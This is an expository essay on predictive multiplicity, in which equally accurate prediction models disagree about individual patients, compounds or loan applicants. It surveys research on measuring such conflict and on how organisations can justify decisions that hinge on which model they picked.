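# Justifying decisions in medicine, drug discovery and lending when equally accurate models disagree

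## How equally accurate models come to disagree about one case

Predictive multiplicity occurs when prediction models with about equal overall performance give different predictions for the same case. It occurs wherever people fit statistical or machine-learning models to past cases and use them to decide about new ones, as hospitals, drug companies and lenders do. An organisation usually uses only one of these models. In many cases any of the others would have led to the same decision, but in the rest the decision depends on which model the organisation happened to pick.

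A case is disputed when equally accurate models lead to different decisions about it, as in three invented examples. A woman has a tumour on one ovary, and her hospital refers patients to a cancer surgeon when their estimated risk of malignancy is 10% or more. Two models with equally good records on past patients put her risk at 7% and 13%. A drug company can afford to test 500 molecules from a library of 20,000 and takes those with the highest predicted activity. One model ranks a certain compound 450th and another ranks it 900th. A lender turns down applicants whose predicted chance of default is above 5%, and two models with the same record on past loans put one applicant's chance at 4% and 6%.

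### From past cases to a decision

A prediction model takes recorded facts about a case (its features) and returns a prediction, often a probability. Developers fit the model to cases whose outcomes they already know, then test it on cases they held back. For the ovarian tumour, the features might be the patient's age, the tumour's size and the level of a blood marker. For the loan, they might be income, debts and payment history. For the compound, the features describe the molecule's structure, and the model predicts its activity in the laboratory. *A decision theoretic approach to model evaluation in computational drug discovery* (2018) lists support vector machines, ridge regression, neural networks and random forests among the kinds of model used to predict this activity.

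The simplest measure of performance is accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that turn out right. It counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equal mistakes. A second measure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Among all pairs of patients in which one has the disease and the other does not, it is the share in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient with the disease. The AUC is 0.5 for a model that cannot tell them apart and 1 for one that always ranks them correctly. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) report an AUC of 0.91 for ADNEX, a model of ovarian malignancy, on 894 women. They also point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, although no woman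 would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

Calibration, which ranking does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives patients a 10% risk of cancer, about one in ten of them has it. The crudest check of calibration compares only the average prediction with the overall rate. In the ADNEX data, 49% of the women had a malignant tumour, so a model that gave every woman a 49% risk would pass this check but be useless to a surgeon.

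All of these are averages over groups. The decision about one patient also depends on the decision threshold, which is the predicted risk at which the decision changes. Choosing a threshold *t* means accepting (1 − *t*)/*t* unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, which is nine at a threshold of 10% and nineteen at 5%. That choice is a judgement about harms, and clinicians differ over it. Van Calster and colleagues report clinicians' thresholds for advanced surgery ranging from 5% to 40%. At a threshold of 10%, the two models lead to different decisions for the woman with estimates of 7% and 13%. At 5% both would lead to her being referred to the surgeon, and at 40% neither would.

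"Equally good" needs a margin too, since two models rarely score the same to the last decimal. The usual definition starts from a baseline model *g*₀, the most accurate one available (and so the one developers would often choose by default), and a tolerance ε. The set of competing models, or Rashomon set, then contains every model *g* of the kind under consideration for which

accuracy(*g*) ≥ accuracy(*g*₀) − ε.

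Many different models can have about the same accuracy. Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same incident. The term also applies when models are compared on a performance measure other than accuracy. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions that were about equally good.

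### How many people two models can disagree on

Suppose models A and B each make a yes-or-no prediction for the same 100 people, and each is wrong about 10 of them. If both are wrong about the same 10, they agree on everybody. If their errors don't overlap, they disagree on 20 people, the 10 that A gets wrong and the 10 that B gets wrong. With only two possible answers, one model must be right whenever they disagree, so each model is right about 10 of those 20 people.

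Equal accuracy guarantees the even split, even if the models share some errors. If they share *k* errors, they disagree on 2 × (10 − *k*) people, and each is right on exactly half of them. Their overall accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either model on the cases where they disagree, though a closer look at those cases might. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that as long as a model makes errors, a different model can in principle distribute them over different people.

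The two models in the example can disagree on at most 20 people, but real pairs of models usually stay well below that maximum because some cases are hard for every model. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a result called the Generalization Disagreement Equality, under which two independently trained models disagree roughly as often as each of them errs. In the example, the models would then disagree on 10 people and share five errors.

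But a developer could have built many more than two models, and each added model can create new disagreements. Suppose ten models each make ten errors on the same 100 people, and no two err on the same person. Every model is 90% accurate, but for each person one model disagrees with the other nine. A less extreme form of this occurs in practice. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks on a standard set of photographs. The networks were wrong on roughly 14% of the images, but there was some disagreement among networks of similar accuracy on up to about half of them. On an easier set of clothing pictures, where the error rate was near 7%, there was typically disagreement on less than 20% of the images.

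More accurate models can disagree more often, even though higher accuracy lowers the maximum possible disagreement. If two models each make two errors in 100 people, they can disagree on at most four. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, prove that models must converge on one another as their error approaches the lowest achievable, provided the cases are more predictable than coin flips. They also argue that models in use are far from that limit. Developers often gain accuracy by moving to more complex models, whose predictions are more sensitive to chance differences in training. These models may make fewer errors overall, but their errors may also overlap less.

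### Where the different models come from

Every choice in building a model has alternatives, and different alternatives can produce models that perform alike. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, distinguishes choices that developers make intentionally, knowing their effect, from those they make by convention and those they make arbitrarily, although most real choices are a mixture of these.

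The first source of disagreement is the sample of past cases. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) built a model to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. They then resampled their data at random, with replacement, and rebuilt the model on each new sample by the same method. With all 40,830 patients, the results were stable, and a patient with an original estimate of 20% received between 15% and 25% from the rebuilt models. With only 500 patients, a patient with the same original estimate received anything from about 0 to 80%, yet the AUC varied little across these models, with 95% of its values between 0.77 and 0.82.

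Even with a large sample, models that use different features can perform similarly overall and still disagree about individual patients. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes a comparison of APACHE II and MPM II, two models that predict death in intensive care, on 11,320 patients. Their ranking performance and calibration were similar, and their average predictions differed by one percentage point. For 19.8% of the patients, however, their predictions differed by more than 20 points. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, and they had only three in common.

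Developers also choose the class of model (a regression equation, say, or a collection of decision trees), its settings, and how to treat awkward data. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) varied such choices in predicting heart disease in England, including how to handle missing values and whether to allow for the long-term trend in the disease. Individual risks changed considerably, but the usual performance measures did not reveal this. They extrapolated that 3.8 million people could be wrongly classified as needing statins depending on the model, mostly because of the trend. The measure developers use to tune the settings also has an effect. In *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, models tuned to different measures often gave very different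 individual risks, although they put more than 70% of patients on the same side of the threshold.

The last source of disagreement is the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. Nobody has a substantive reason to prefer one seed to another, but in a neural network the seed can determine the starting weights, the order in which training cases arrive and which units the training procedure temporarily switches off. Apicella and colleagues varied these one at a time and found that the starting weights caused most of the disagreement on tabular data, the rows and columns that hospitals and lenders mostly hold.

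Few studies vary the sources of disagreement together, so it is harder to say how much each contributes. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) made the fullest attempt covered here, in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. They built a model of ovarian malignancy in 594 ways, varying the method, the definition of measurements and the hospital that supplied the training patients. They ran each version on 100 random samples and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 women. The table gives the averages per woman at a decision threshold of 10%.

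| What varied | Training patients | Width of the middle 95% of risk estimates | Models contradicting the majority decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample only | 400 | 22 points | 6% |
| Sample only | 10,000 | 4 points | 1% |
| Everything | 400 | 46 points | 12% |
| Everything | 10,000 | 39 points | 11% |

More data nearly eliminated the disagreement that came from sampling but barely reduced the rest. The models did not perform strictly equally well. With 10,000 training patients (artificial records generated from those of real patients), the AUC ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and a narrow limit on differences in AUC would have excluded some of the outliers. But all 59,400 models used the same six predictors, and the intensive-care comparison suggests that different predictors would have made the estimates differ more.

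The opposite mistake is to vary only the models' settings. Frohnapfel and colleagues built artificial data in which no model could predict the labels of half the cases, so good models should split evenly on them. Ten thousand decision trees with varied settings, all trained on the same sample, still largely agreed on those cases, while two hundred trees trained on resampled data came close to an even split. The study used a generous accuracy tolerance of ten percentage points, but it still seems right that retraining on a single fixed sample can hide disputed cases.

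### Same prediction, different grounds

Models can also agree on every available case but differ in how they reach their predictions. Black and colleagues call this procedural multiplicity. In their example, two credit-scoring models make identical predictions on every point, but the explanation for one relies on the applicant's gender and the explanation for the other on income and tax payments. Models that make different predictions always differ in procedure too.

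Differences between equally accurate models may appear later, when conditions change. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) describes a study in which he and 39 colleagues trained several copies of the same system, usually differing only in their random starting weights, and confirmed that the copies did almost equally well on ordinary test data. In stress tests, which used inputs such as pixelated images or medical records with the time of day altered, the copies' performance varied much more, sometimes by an order of magnitude. Among the clinical risk models, the starting weights affected how strongly predictions depended on physicians' behaviour. At a hospital with different working habits, models that had seemed equivalent could therefore give noticeably different estimates of patients' risks.

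### Why group data cannot show one person's true risk

The two estimates for the woman with the ovarian tumour, 7% and 13%, can both be correct, because each is in effect a frequency in a group and she belongs to both groups. Perhaps 7 in 100 women of her age with a tumour of that size had cancer, and 13 in 100 women with her blood marker level and ultrasound findings did. Philosophers call the question of which group supplies her probability the reference class problem. Stern traces it to John Venn, who observed in 1866 that any individual belongs to an indefinite number of classes. *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives the example of a man named Sam, whose risk of dying within 12 months depends on the background variables one selects. Using everything known about Sam does not solve the problem, because then nobody else is left in the group to count.

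Stern gives a small example that can be checked by hand. Of six patients, three will have the event. A method sorts them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. There are nine ways to do this (three choices of the two high-risk patients with the event, times three choices of the one without), and all nine have identical calibration and ranking performance. Yet every patient's classification depends on which of the nine is used. Each patient who will have the event is in the high-risk group under six of them and in the low-risk group under three, and the reverse is true for the other patients.

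Waiting for the outcome does not show which probability was right for one person either. The woman's tumour is malignant or benign, and either result is compatible with both 7% and 13%. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein show in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) that even a long record can fail to settle individual probabilities. They imagine two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked half of all days at random before time began and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The two worlds' weather records look the same, but the probability of rain on any given day is 50% in the first and either 0 or 100% in the second. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) makes a related criticism, that people infer what one member's risk score means from the group's frequencies without giving an argument for the inference.

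Roth and colleagues note that models can be calibrated on a large collection of groups and still disagree substantially about individuals. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues against seeing this as a difficulty, since one can choose a prediction method that guarantees calibration on the sets one is interested in. That is reasonable advice about choosing a method, but it leaves open which sets should be of interest.

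Their main result limits this scepticism, because it shows that when two models disagree widely about many people, data can expose a fault in at least one of them. If one model gives each of 1,000 women a 7% risk of cancer and the other gives each of them 13%, the first implies about 70 cancers and the second about 130. Counting the actual cases will show that at least one model is wrong. That model's developers can then correct it for this group, which also makes it more accurate overall. Even a count of 130 would not establish that each woman's own risk was 13%. With only 20 such women, the expected numbers are 1.4 and 2.6, too close for any count to tell the models apart reliably.

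## What a justification has to show

In the earlier example, a lender with a 5% limit turns down an applicant because its model puts her chance of default at 6%, though an equally accurate model puts it at 4%. If she asks why, the lender can explain how its model reached 6%, perhaps by pointing to her debts. To justify the decision, it has to give a reason why it is acceptable to base the decision on that output. An explanation can be complete and correct without giving such a reason.

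US credit law mostly requires explanations. Black and colleagues point out that the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders to give applicants the main reasons for an adverse decision. A lender has to defend how it makes decisions only if it faces a charge of disparate impact, meaning that its practice disadvantages a legally protected group. Even so, Black and colleagues think the statutes presuppose that lenders have good reasons for their decisions.

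### Why accuracy seemed to be enough

Lenders could once hope to give such a reason by saying that they used the most accurate model. Black and colleagues argue that this no longer works. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Accuracy is the main measure of how good a model is.
2. If only one model reached the highest accuracy, the aim of being accurate would be enough to justify using it.
3. In fact several models usually reach about the same accuracy, and some of them would reverse the decision about a given person.
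4. Accuracy alone therefore cannot tell that person why this model decided the case and not one of the others.

Black and colleagues accept the first premise only for the sake of argument, and there is good reason to reject it. A lender usually loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan, so it may prefer to compare models by expected profit. Models that are equally accurate may differ in expected profit. But many models can also have about the same expected profit, so a better measure may shrink the set of competing models without reducing it to one.

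A small lead in measured accuracy may not show that a lender's model is the most accurate, because developers can only estimate accuracy from the cases they have. Suppose two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 past loans, and the first is correct on 55 of them and the second on the other 45. The first model is then one percentage point more accurate on those 1,000 loans. If the two models were equally good, chance would still give one or the other a lead at least this large more than a third of the time.

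An equally accurate model that would reverse a decision casts doubt on it only if the lender might sensibly have built and used that model, such as one with a different random seed or an equally defensible set of features. Without this condition, the objection could be raised against any decision. Black and colleagues say that a reversing model always exists in theory, though developers may not be able to find it in practice. For example, a rule could accept one rejected applicant and otherwise copy the lender's model, with practically the same accuracy over thousands of loans. An applicant with a 90% chance of default could point to such a rule, and nobody would think it cast doubt on the lender's decision.

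With that restriction, the argument seems sound, but it shows only that accuracy gives the lender no reason to choose one of the best models over another. Accuracy is still a good reason to reject worse models. To choose among the best, the lender needs a further reason, which might come from a selection rule (written criteria beyond accuracy, fixed in advance).

### Whether anyone has a right to a different model

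One reply is that the applicant has no right to the other model. Kim (2022) makes a version of this point in *Race-Aware Algorithms*. Kim considers whether developers who change a model to reduce racial bias discriminate against white people who would have done better under the unchanged model, and answers that there was no single correct model to begin with, so there is no clear baseline against which anyone has lost out. Particular people "cannot necessarily claim" that the change disrupted an entitlement of theirs. Black and colleagues make the point more strongly, saying that no one is entitled to have a particular model chosen over an equally accurate one.

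This seems right but incomplete. The applicant has no claim to the 4% model merely because it suits her, but she can ask why the lender used the 6% model without claiming a right to the other one. Similarly, if two people are equally qualified for a job, neither has a right to it, but the one who is rejected can still ask how the employer chose. Saying that they had no right to the job doesn't answer that question. Black and colleagues also extend Kim's point, arguing that if choosing by accuracy doesn't entitle anyone to a favourable prediction, it doesn't condemn anyone to an unfavourable one either.

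Giving each person who complains the model that favours them would not work, because other people have complaints too. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) notes that choosing among good models usually means favouring some individuals over similar ones. If a hospital has ten places on a treatment programme, a model that moves one patient into the top ten moves another out, and that patient can make the same complaint.

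Better prediction might not help either. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Allocation Multiplicity* that when there are more qualified candidates than resources, many different allocations can achieve the same utility. Suppose 30 patients would benefit equally from a hospital's ten places. Even if the hospital knew this for certain, it would still need a reason for choosing these ten patients over the others, and its model's performance could not provide one.

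### When every lender uses the same model

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman give a different reply. As Black and colleagues summarise it, arbitrariness is a problem only when one system excludes a person from a whole range of opportunities. A lender that picks borrowers poorly harms its own business, but Creel and Hellman think it has no duty to applicants to run that business efficiently. An applicant rejected because of one lender's quirks can also try another lender, unless they all rely on the same system. Losing all access to credit can seriously damage someone's life, so it needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule doesn't provide one.

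Black and colleagues object that US credit law seems to guard against arbitrary decisions whether or not the applicant can turn to other lenders. The argument they object to also depends on alternatives that many people lack. A woman with an ovarian tumour usually attends one hospital, and she is unlikely to know that another hospital's model would have given her a different risk estimate. In drug discovery, the decision is about a compound, which cannot be wronged, so a company owes its justification to the people who pay for the tests and, less directly, to the patients who might need the drug.

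Still, Creel and Hellman's concern suggests that disagreement between firms can be good. Suppose two lenders each wrongly turn down 10% of the applicants who would repay. If they use the same model, 100 out of every 1,000 such applicants can't borrow from either. If they use models whose errors are unrelated, the number falls to 10. The drawback is that more people who will default also get loans. If each lender wrongly accepts 10% of these applicants, 100 in 1,000 get a loan somewhere when the lenders share a model, and 190 do when their models' errors are unrelated.

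Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, give a reason for variety that doesn't depend on fairness to applicants. They show that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. An invented example shows how this can happen. Two lenders can each make one more loan, and of three applicants only one will repay. Each lender has its own model, which ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and last 20% of the time. The first lender takes the top name on its list. If that isn't the good applicant, the second lender's model has a 70% chance of ranking her above the one remaining rival. She therefore gets a loan with probability

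0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

If both lenders instead use the same better model, it ranks her first 65% of the time, second 20% and last 15%. The second lender has to take the next name on the list, so she gets a loan only if she ranks first or second, which happens 85% of the time. The first lender does better than before, but the two lenders together do worse.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) accepts an informational argument of this kind, provided that the shared algorithm is on a par with each of the varied ones. It doubts that monoculture makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics have supposed. Much depends on how far the alternative models' errors are unrelated. Both examples above assumed that they were, but the existence of many good models doesn't guarantee this. *Monoculture Robust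 Learning* (2026) notes that standard training often fails to produce the available diversity unless developers aim for it. Ganesh and colleagues add that developers who use popular models or settings without checking that they suit the task tend to end up with models that behave alike. Lenders may also buy from the same vendor or rely on the same credit scores.

The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, whom Black and colleagues discuss, took differences between credit bureaus' scores as a sign that many of the assessments were arbitrary. They cited a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had credit scores that differed by at least 50 points between three bureaus. Someone worried about monoculture would see the same differences as a protection. *Consistently arbitrary or arbitrarily consistent* (Gur-Arieh and Lee, 2025) addresses this tension between homogenization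 and multiplicity.

The tension depends partly on what each lender owes an applicant. The lender owes her a reason for using its own model, but it doesn't have to show that every other lender would agree. The possibility that another lender may lend to her is not a reason for turning her down. A regulator who cares about access to credit can consistently want lenders' models to differ and want each lender to be able to defend its own.

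### Arbitrary choices and random ones

In Black and colleagues' usage, a lender that has run out of reasons for preferring one model to another can still make a choice that isn't arbitrary. They call a choice arbitrary when nobody considered it, perhaps because nobody knew there was a choice to make, and random when someone purposely left it to chance. They quote the legal scholars Perry and Zarsky, who write that "the decision to opt for chance must be reasoned." An example is a lottery for public housing among equally needy applicants.

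Suppose one developer leaves the random seed at the software's default value and deploys the resulting model. Another trains 100 models, keeps the 40 that meet written criteria, draws one of them by lot and records why. A loan applicant might have the same chance of approval either way, but only the second developer can tell her which models were in the draw, why only those were included, and why there were no further grounds for choosing among them.

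Deliberate randomness makes most sense when choosing between claims that are equal in every respect that should count, and when nobody can easily learn more. If another scan would show whether the woman's tumour is likely to be malignant, the hospital should order the scan rather than draw lots between two models.

### Whether one person has a true risk

Justification would be easier if the applicant had a true risk of default that the lender could discover. The lender could then use whichever estimate, 4% or 6%, was closer to it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a number exists. On one view, her risk is a fact about her, just as a coin's bias is a fact about the coin. On another, only groups have risks, and 6% is the rate of default among people who resemble her in certain respects. On a third, a probability is a credence, or degree of belief.

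Jonathan Fuller has defended the third view for medicine, arguing that doctors avoid some important problems by interpreting probabilities as credences about individual cases. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, objects that Fuller has misidentified the issue and so doesn't solve it. Doctors do seem to face the choice of reference class whichever view they take. A doctor deciding how strongly to believe that the woman's tumour is malignant must still choose between the 7% and the 13%, which are frequencies in different groups.

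Data are more useful when two models disagree about many people. Roth and colleagues turn the counting test described earlier into a general procedure. Developers take all the cases on which the models differ by more than, say, five percentage points, and separate those where model A gives the higher risk from those where model B does. Within each group, the two average predictions are more than five points apart, so the observed rate must be more than 2.5 points from at least one of them. If the group is large enough to measure that rate reliably, the developers can correct the faulty model there, which lowers its squared error (the average squared gap between predictions and outcomes). They then look for large disagreements again. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop, which happens when the models roughly agree about nearly everyone.

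If a lender's two models differ greatly on many applicants and it has enough data to run this procedure, it therefore has no excuse for simply picking one. This limits the argument from equal accuracy, since the models may look equally good only because nobody has examined the cases on which they differ. But the procedure may not help the applicant. Her two estimates are only two points apart, so models that agree to within five points can still put her on opposite sides of the 5% threshold. Roth and colleagues also say that their method doesn't produce "correct" individual probabilities.

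If its model is well calibrated, the lender can tell the applicant that about 6% of past applicants with similar features defaulted, but it shouldn't tell her that her true risk is 6%. It can also explain why it used those features and not others. She can examine and dispute those reasons, but she couldn't do that with a bare claim about her true risk.

### How lay people judge disputed decisions

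For *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed US adults online and analysed 358 responses. Participants first learned that equally good models can make different mistakes, and had to pass a comprehension check. Each then considered a model for one of eight tasks, which included detecting tumours, choosing people for tax audits and upgrading airline passengers, but not lending. They answered four questions about the model's fairness on a seven-point scale, then answered them again after learning that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but sometimes disagreed with the first model.

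Meyer and colleagues had expected fairness ratings to fall, but on average they didn't change significantly (p = 0.70). In an exploratory analysis, ratings of whether the model would make good and fair decisions fell slightly, by 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the model rose slightly, by 0.13. More importantly, participants never learned whether the two models disagreed about them, and Meyer and colleagues suspect that this information would have lowered the ratings. The models do disagree about the applicant with estimates of 4% and 6%, so the survey is weak evidence that she would find the lender's decision fair.

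Participants had much stronger views about what to do when the models disagree. Each made eight choices between pairs of methods, some of which carried a small extra cost. When letting a human expert decide was an option, they chose it 79.5% of the time, and the preference was stronger for high-stakes tasks. They chose a random outcome only 27.9% of the time. They also generally disliked sticking with the original model's decision, though usually less than a random one. The difference is slightly odd, because someone who encounters the system only once faces much the same gamble either way. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may value the predictability and accountability of a fixed model.

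The survey can't show that people are right to prefer human experts. An expert who sees the model's score may follow it, in which case the decision still depends on which model the organisation picked. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tests for this in a field experiment in selective college admissions, which randomly assigned which of two equally accurate models' scores each reviewer saw. If applicants do better when the reviewer sees the more favourable score, the choice of model has affected the outcome despite the human review. A hospital or lender could run the same test on its own staff.

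### What a justification must contain

An organisation that decides by one of several equally good models should be able to give:

- **Reasons for the model.** It should say which alternatives it considered and what, besides accuracy, decided between them. If chance decided, it should say why chance was appropriate.
- **Reasons for using the model on this case.** It should have evidence that the model works well for cases like this one, and it should know whether other good models would have led to a different decision. If they would have, it needs a reason for not seeking more information or passing the case to a person.
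- **A way to contest the result.** The applicant or patient should be able to correct wrong facts and put the case to someone who has the power to change the decision and does more than repeat the model's score. For a compound, a chemist on the project can play this part by arguing for a test that the model's ranking would rule out.

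## Finding the cases on which models conflict

A lender can say whether other good models would have reversed a decision only if it has looked for such models. The search has four steps:

1. Choose the performance metric and the tolerance before looking at any individual case.
2. Build the set of competing models.
3. Score every case by how much these models disagree about it.
4. Report the results for everyone together and for each subgroup separately.

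Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, point out that a model with slightly more errors on past cases may perform best in use. They advise making the tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes that model, and developers can use confidence intervals to judge how wide that is. In the earlier example with 1,000 past loans, two equally good models could easily differ by one percentage point by chance, so a tolerance of one or two points is reasonable. With 100,000 loans, differences due to chance would be about a tenth as large, and a tolerance of two points would let in models that are clearly worse. Marx and colleagues also compute their results for every possible tolerance, so developers can show how the amount of conflict changes with the tolerance instead of relying on one number.

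### Measuring conflict

Suppose a lender has 20 competing models, and for one applicant 14 of them predict repayment and 6 predict default. Frohnapfel and colleagues define the conflict ratio as the share of models that vote with the minority. If *n*₁ models predict default and *n*₀ predict repayment, then

conflict ratio = min(*n*₁, *n*₀) / (*n*₁ + *n*₀) = min(6, 14) / 20 = 0.3.

The ratio is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. It measures disagreement, not the applicant's chance of default, so it would also be 0.3 if 14 models predicted default and 6 predicted repayment.

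Votes don't show how far apart the models' risk estimates are. For that, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, use the viable prediction range, which runs from the lowest to the highest risk that any competing model assigns to a case *x*:

viable prediction range = [min *g*(*x*), max *g*(*x*)], over all competing models *g*.

If the range for a loan applicant is 3% to 8%, the case is disputed because the range crosses the lender's 5% limit. A range of 6% to 30% is much wider, but every model in the set would lead the lender to turn the applicant down.

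Neither measure requires knowing the outcome, so a lender that keeps a few alternative models can compute both for each new applicant, as Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend.

Ambiguity and discrepancy describe a whole group of *n* cases. Let *d*ᵢ(*g*) be 1 if model *g* gives case *i* a different prediction from the baseline model's, and 0 if it gives the same one. Then

ambiguity = (1/*n*) Σᵢ max *d*ᵢ(*g*)

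discrepancy = max (1/*n*) Σᵢ *d*ᵢ(*g*),

where each maximum is over all competing models. The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. To find the ambiguity, one goes through the cases and counts those that at least one competing model would change. To find the discrepancy, one goes through the models, counts how many cases each would change, and keeps the largest count.

The earlier example of ten models that each err on a different ten of 100 people shows how much the measures can differ. Replacing the baseline with any of the other models changes 20 predictions, so the discrepancy is 20%. But each of the 100 people would get a different prediction from at least one other model, so the ambiguity is 100%. Each person's conflict ratio is only 0.1, because nine of the ten models agree on any given person.

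Accuracy limits discrepancy but not ambiguity. Marx and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no predictions, discrepancy is at most the tolerance plus twice the baseline's error rate. If the baseline is wrong on 10% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, discrepancy can be at most 21%.

Ambiguity counts a case even if only one model in a thousand disagrees with the rest. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore also report δ-ambiguity, the share of cases with a conflict ratio above a chosen level δ. At δ = 0 this is ordinary ambiguity, and at δ = 0.4 it includes only cases on which the models are split almost evenly. In the example with ten models, it falls from 100% at δ = 0 to 0% at δ = 0.1.

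### Searching for competing models

The most direct way to learn whether a good model could reverse a decision is to try to build one. Suppose the lender's model puts an applicant's risk at 6%. A developer can refit the model to the same past loans, requiring it to put this applicant's risk at 5% or less but otherwise making it perform as well as possible. If the new model's performance is within the tolerance, the case is disputed. If even the best model that meets the requirement falls outside the tolerance, no competing model of that kind would accept her.

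Watson-Daniels and colleagues apply this constrained retraining to logistic regression, a standard equation for predicting probabilities. For each case, they try 11 target risks between 1% and 99%. The lowest and highest targets that a competing model can meet give a cautious estimate of the viable prediction range. A thousand patients can require about 11,000 rounds of fitting.

Marx and colleagues study linear classifiers, which make yes-or-no predictions by adding up weighted features and comparing the total with a cut-off. For each case, they look for the most accurate classifier that reverses the baseline's prediction. To measure discrepancy, they instead look for the single model that changes the most predictions within the set of similarly accurate models. They allowed up to six hours of computing for each measure on each dataset. If the time runs out, the software still returns upper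 and lower bounds.

These methods can give exact answers only for simple kinds of model, and only when the fitting procedure optimises the metric that defines the set. For example, when Watson-Daniels and colleagues define the set by AUC, their method can miss some conflicts because it fits each model to a measure other than AUC.

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, and a sparse tree has few end points, or leaves. The TreeFarms algorithm finds the whole set of sparse trees within the tolerance, provided every feature is a yes-or-no fact. It scores each tree by its accuracy minus a penalty for each leaf, which favours small trees.

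For most other kinds of model, developers can only use a sample. Frohnapfel and colleagues find the best model they can, then train many others on randomly resampled data, with varied settings and random seeds, and keep those within the tolerance. To check how much this misses, they compared it with TreeFarms on records of US defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The full set of more than two million trees had an ambiguity of 52%, compared with 48% for 500 retrained trees.

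A larger sample can miss many more conflicts if its models are too alike. Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 linear models on COMPAS data, varying only the penalties that keep the weights small. These models gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, while the exact figures for linear classifiers were 44% and 17%. The two studies used different kinds of model and different tolerances, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that how the models are varied matters more than how many there are.

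Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this more directly on US census survey data, by predicting whether people have a job. They trained 253 trees with varied settings in each of several ways. Trees trained on the same 7,000 people revealed the fewest disputed cases. Resampling those 7,000 people for each tree revealed about as many disputed cases as drawing 7,000 new people each time, which few organisations could afford to do. Leaving out one of the 13 features at random revealed fewer than resampling did. Resampling also helped in nearly all of their tests with other datasets and kinds of model.

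Sampling can also overstate strong conflict. On two of the three datasets that Frohnapfel and colleagues used to compare the methods, the retrained trees disagreed more sharply than the full set did. TreeFarms counts every tree equally, including those a developer would be unlikely to build, while retraining produces the trees that ordinary development tends to produce. A conflict ratio therefore depends on how developers assembled the pool. If the lender added ten near-copies of one of the 14 models that predict repayment, the applicant's ratio would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 without any new information about her.

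Constrained retraining shows whether any model of a given kind could reverse a decision, including models that nobody would have found without looking for them, while resampling shows roughly how often ordinary development would have reversed it. An alternative model counts against a decision only if the lender might sensibly have built it, so the resampling result seems closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know. Constrained retraining is more useful to someone who wants to rule out a reversal.

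### How much conflict the searches find

Marx and colleagues measured conflict on eight datasets about reoffending in the United States. With a tolerance of one percentage point of accuracy, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. The COMPAS data covered 5,380 people, and the best linear classifier misclassified 33% of them. One competing model changed the predictions for 17% of the 5,380, well below the 66% that the bound on discrepancy allows. It also changed 15% of predictions on cases held back from training.

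Watson-Daniels and colleagues studied seven datasets from medicine, lending and criminal justice, and counted a conflict when a competing model changed a person's predicted risk by at least 20 percentage points. They allowed competing models a tolerance of 0.01 in logistic loss, a penalty that grows as predicted probabilities move away from the outcomes. The table shows their results for three datasets beside the COMPAS result of Marx and colleagues.

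| Study | Predicted outcome | What counts as conflict | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | Rearrest | Reversed prediction | 44% | 17% |
| Watson-Daniels and colleagues | Rearrest | Risk changes by 20 points or more | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Watson-Daniels and colleagues | Breast cancer | Risk changes by 20 points or more | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Watson-Daniels and colleagues | Sleep apnoea | Risk changes by 20 points or more | 95.8% | 1.2% |

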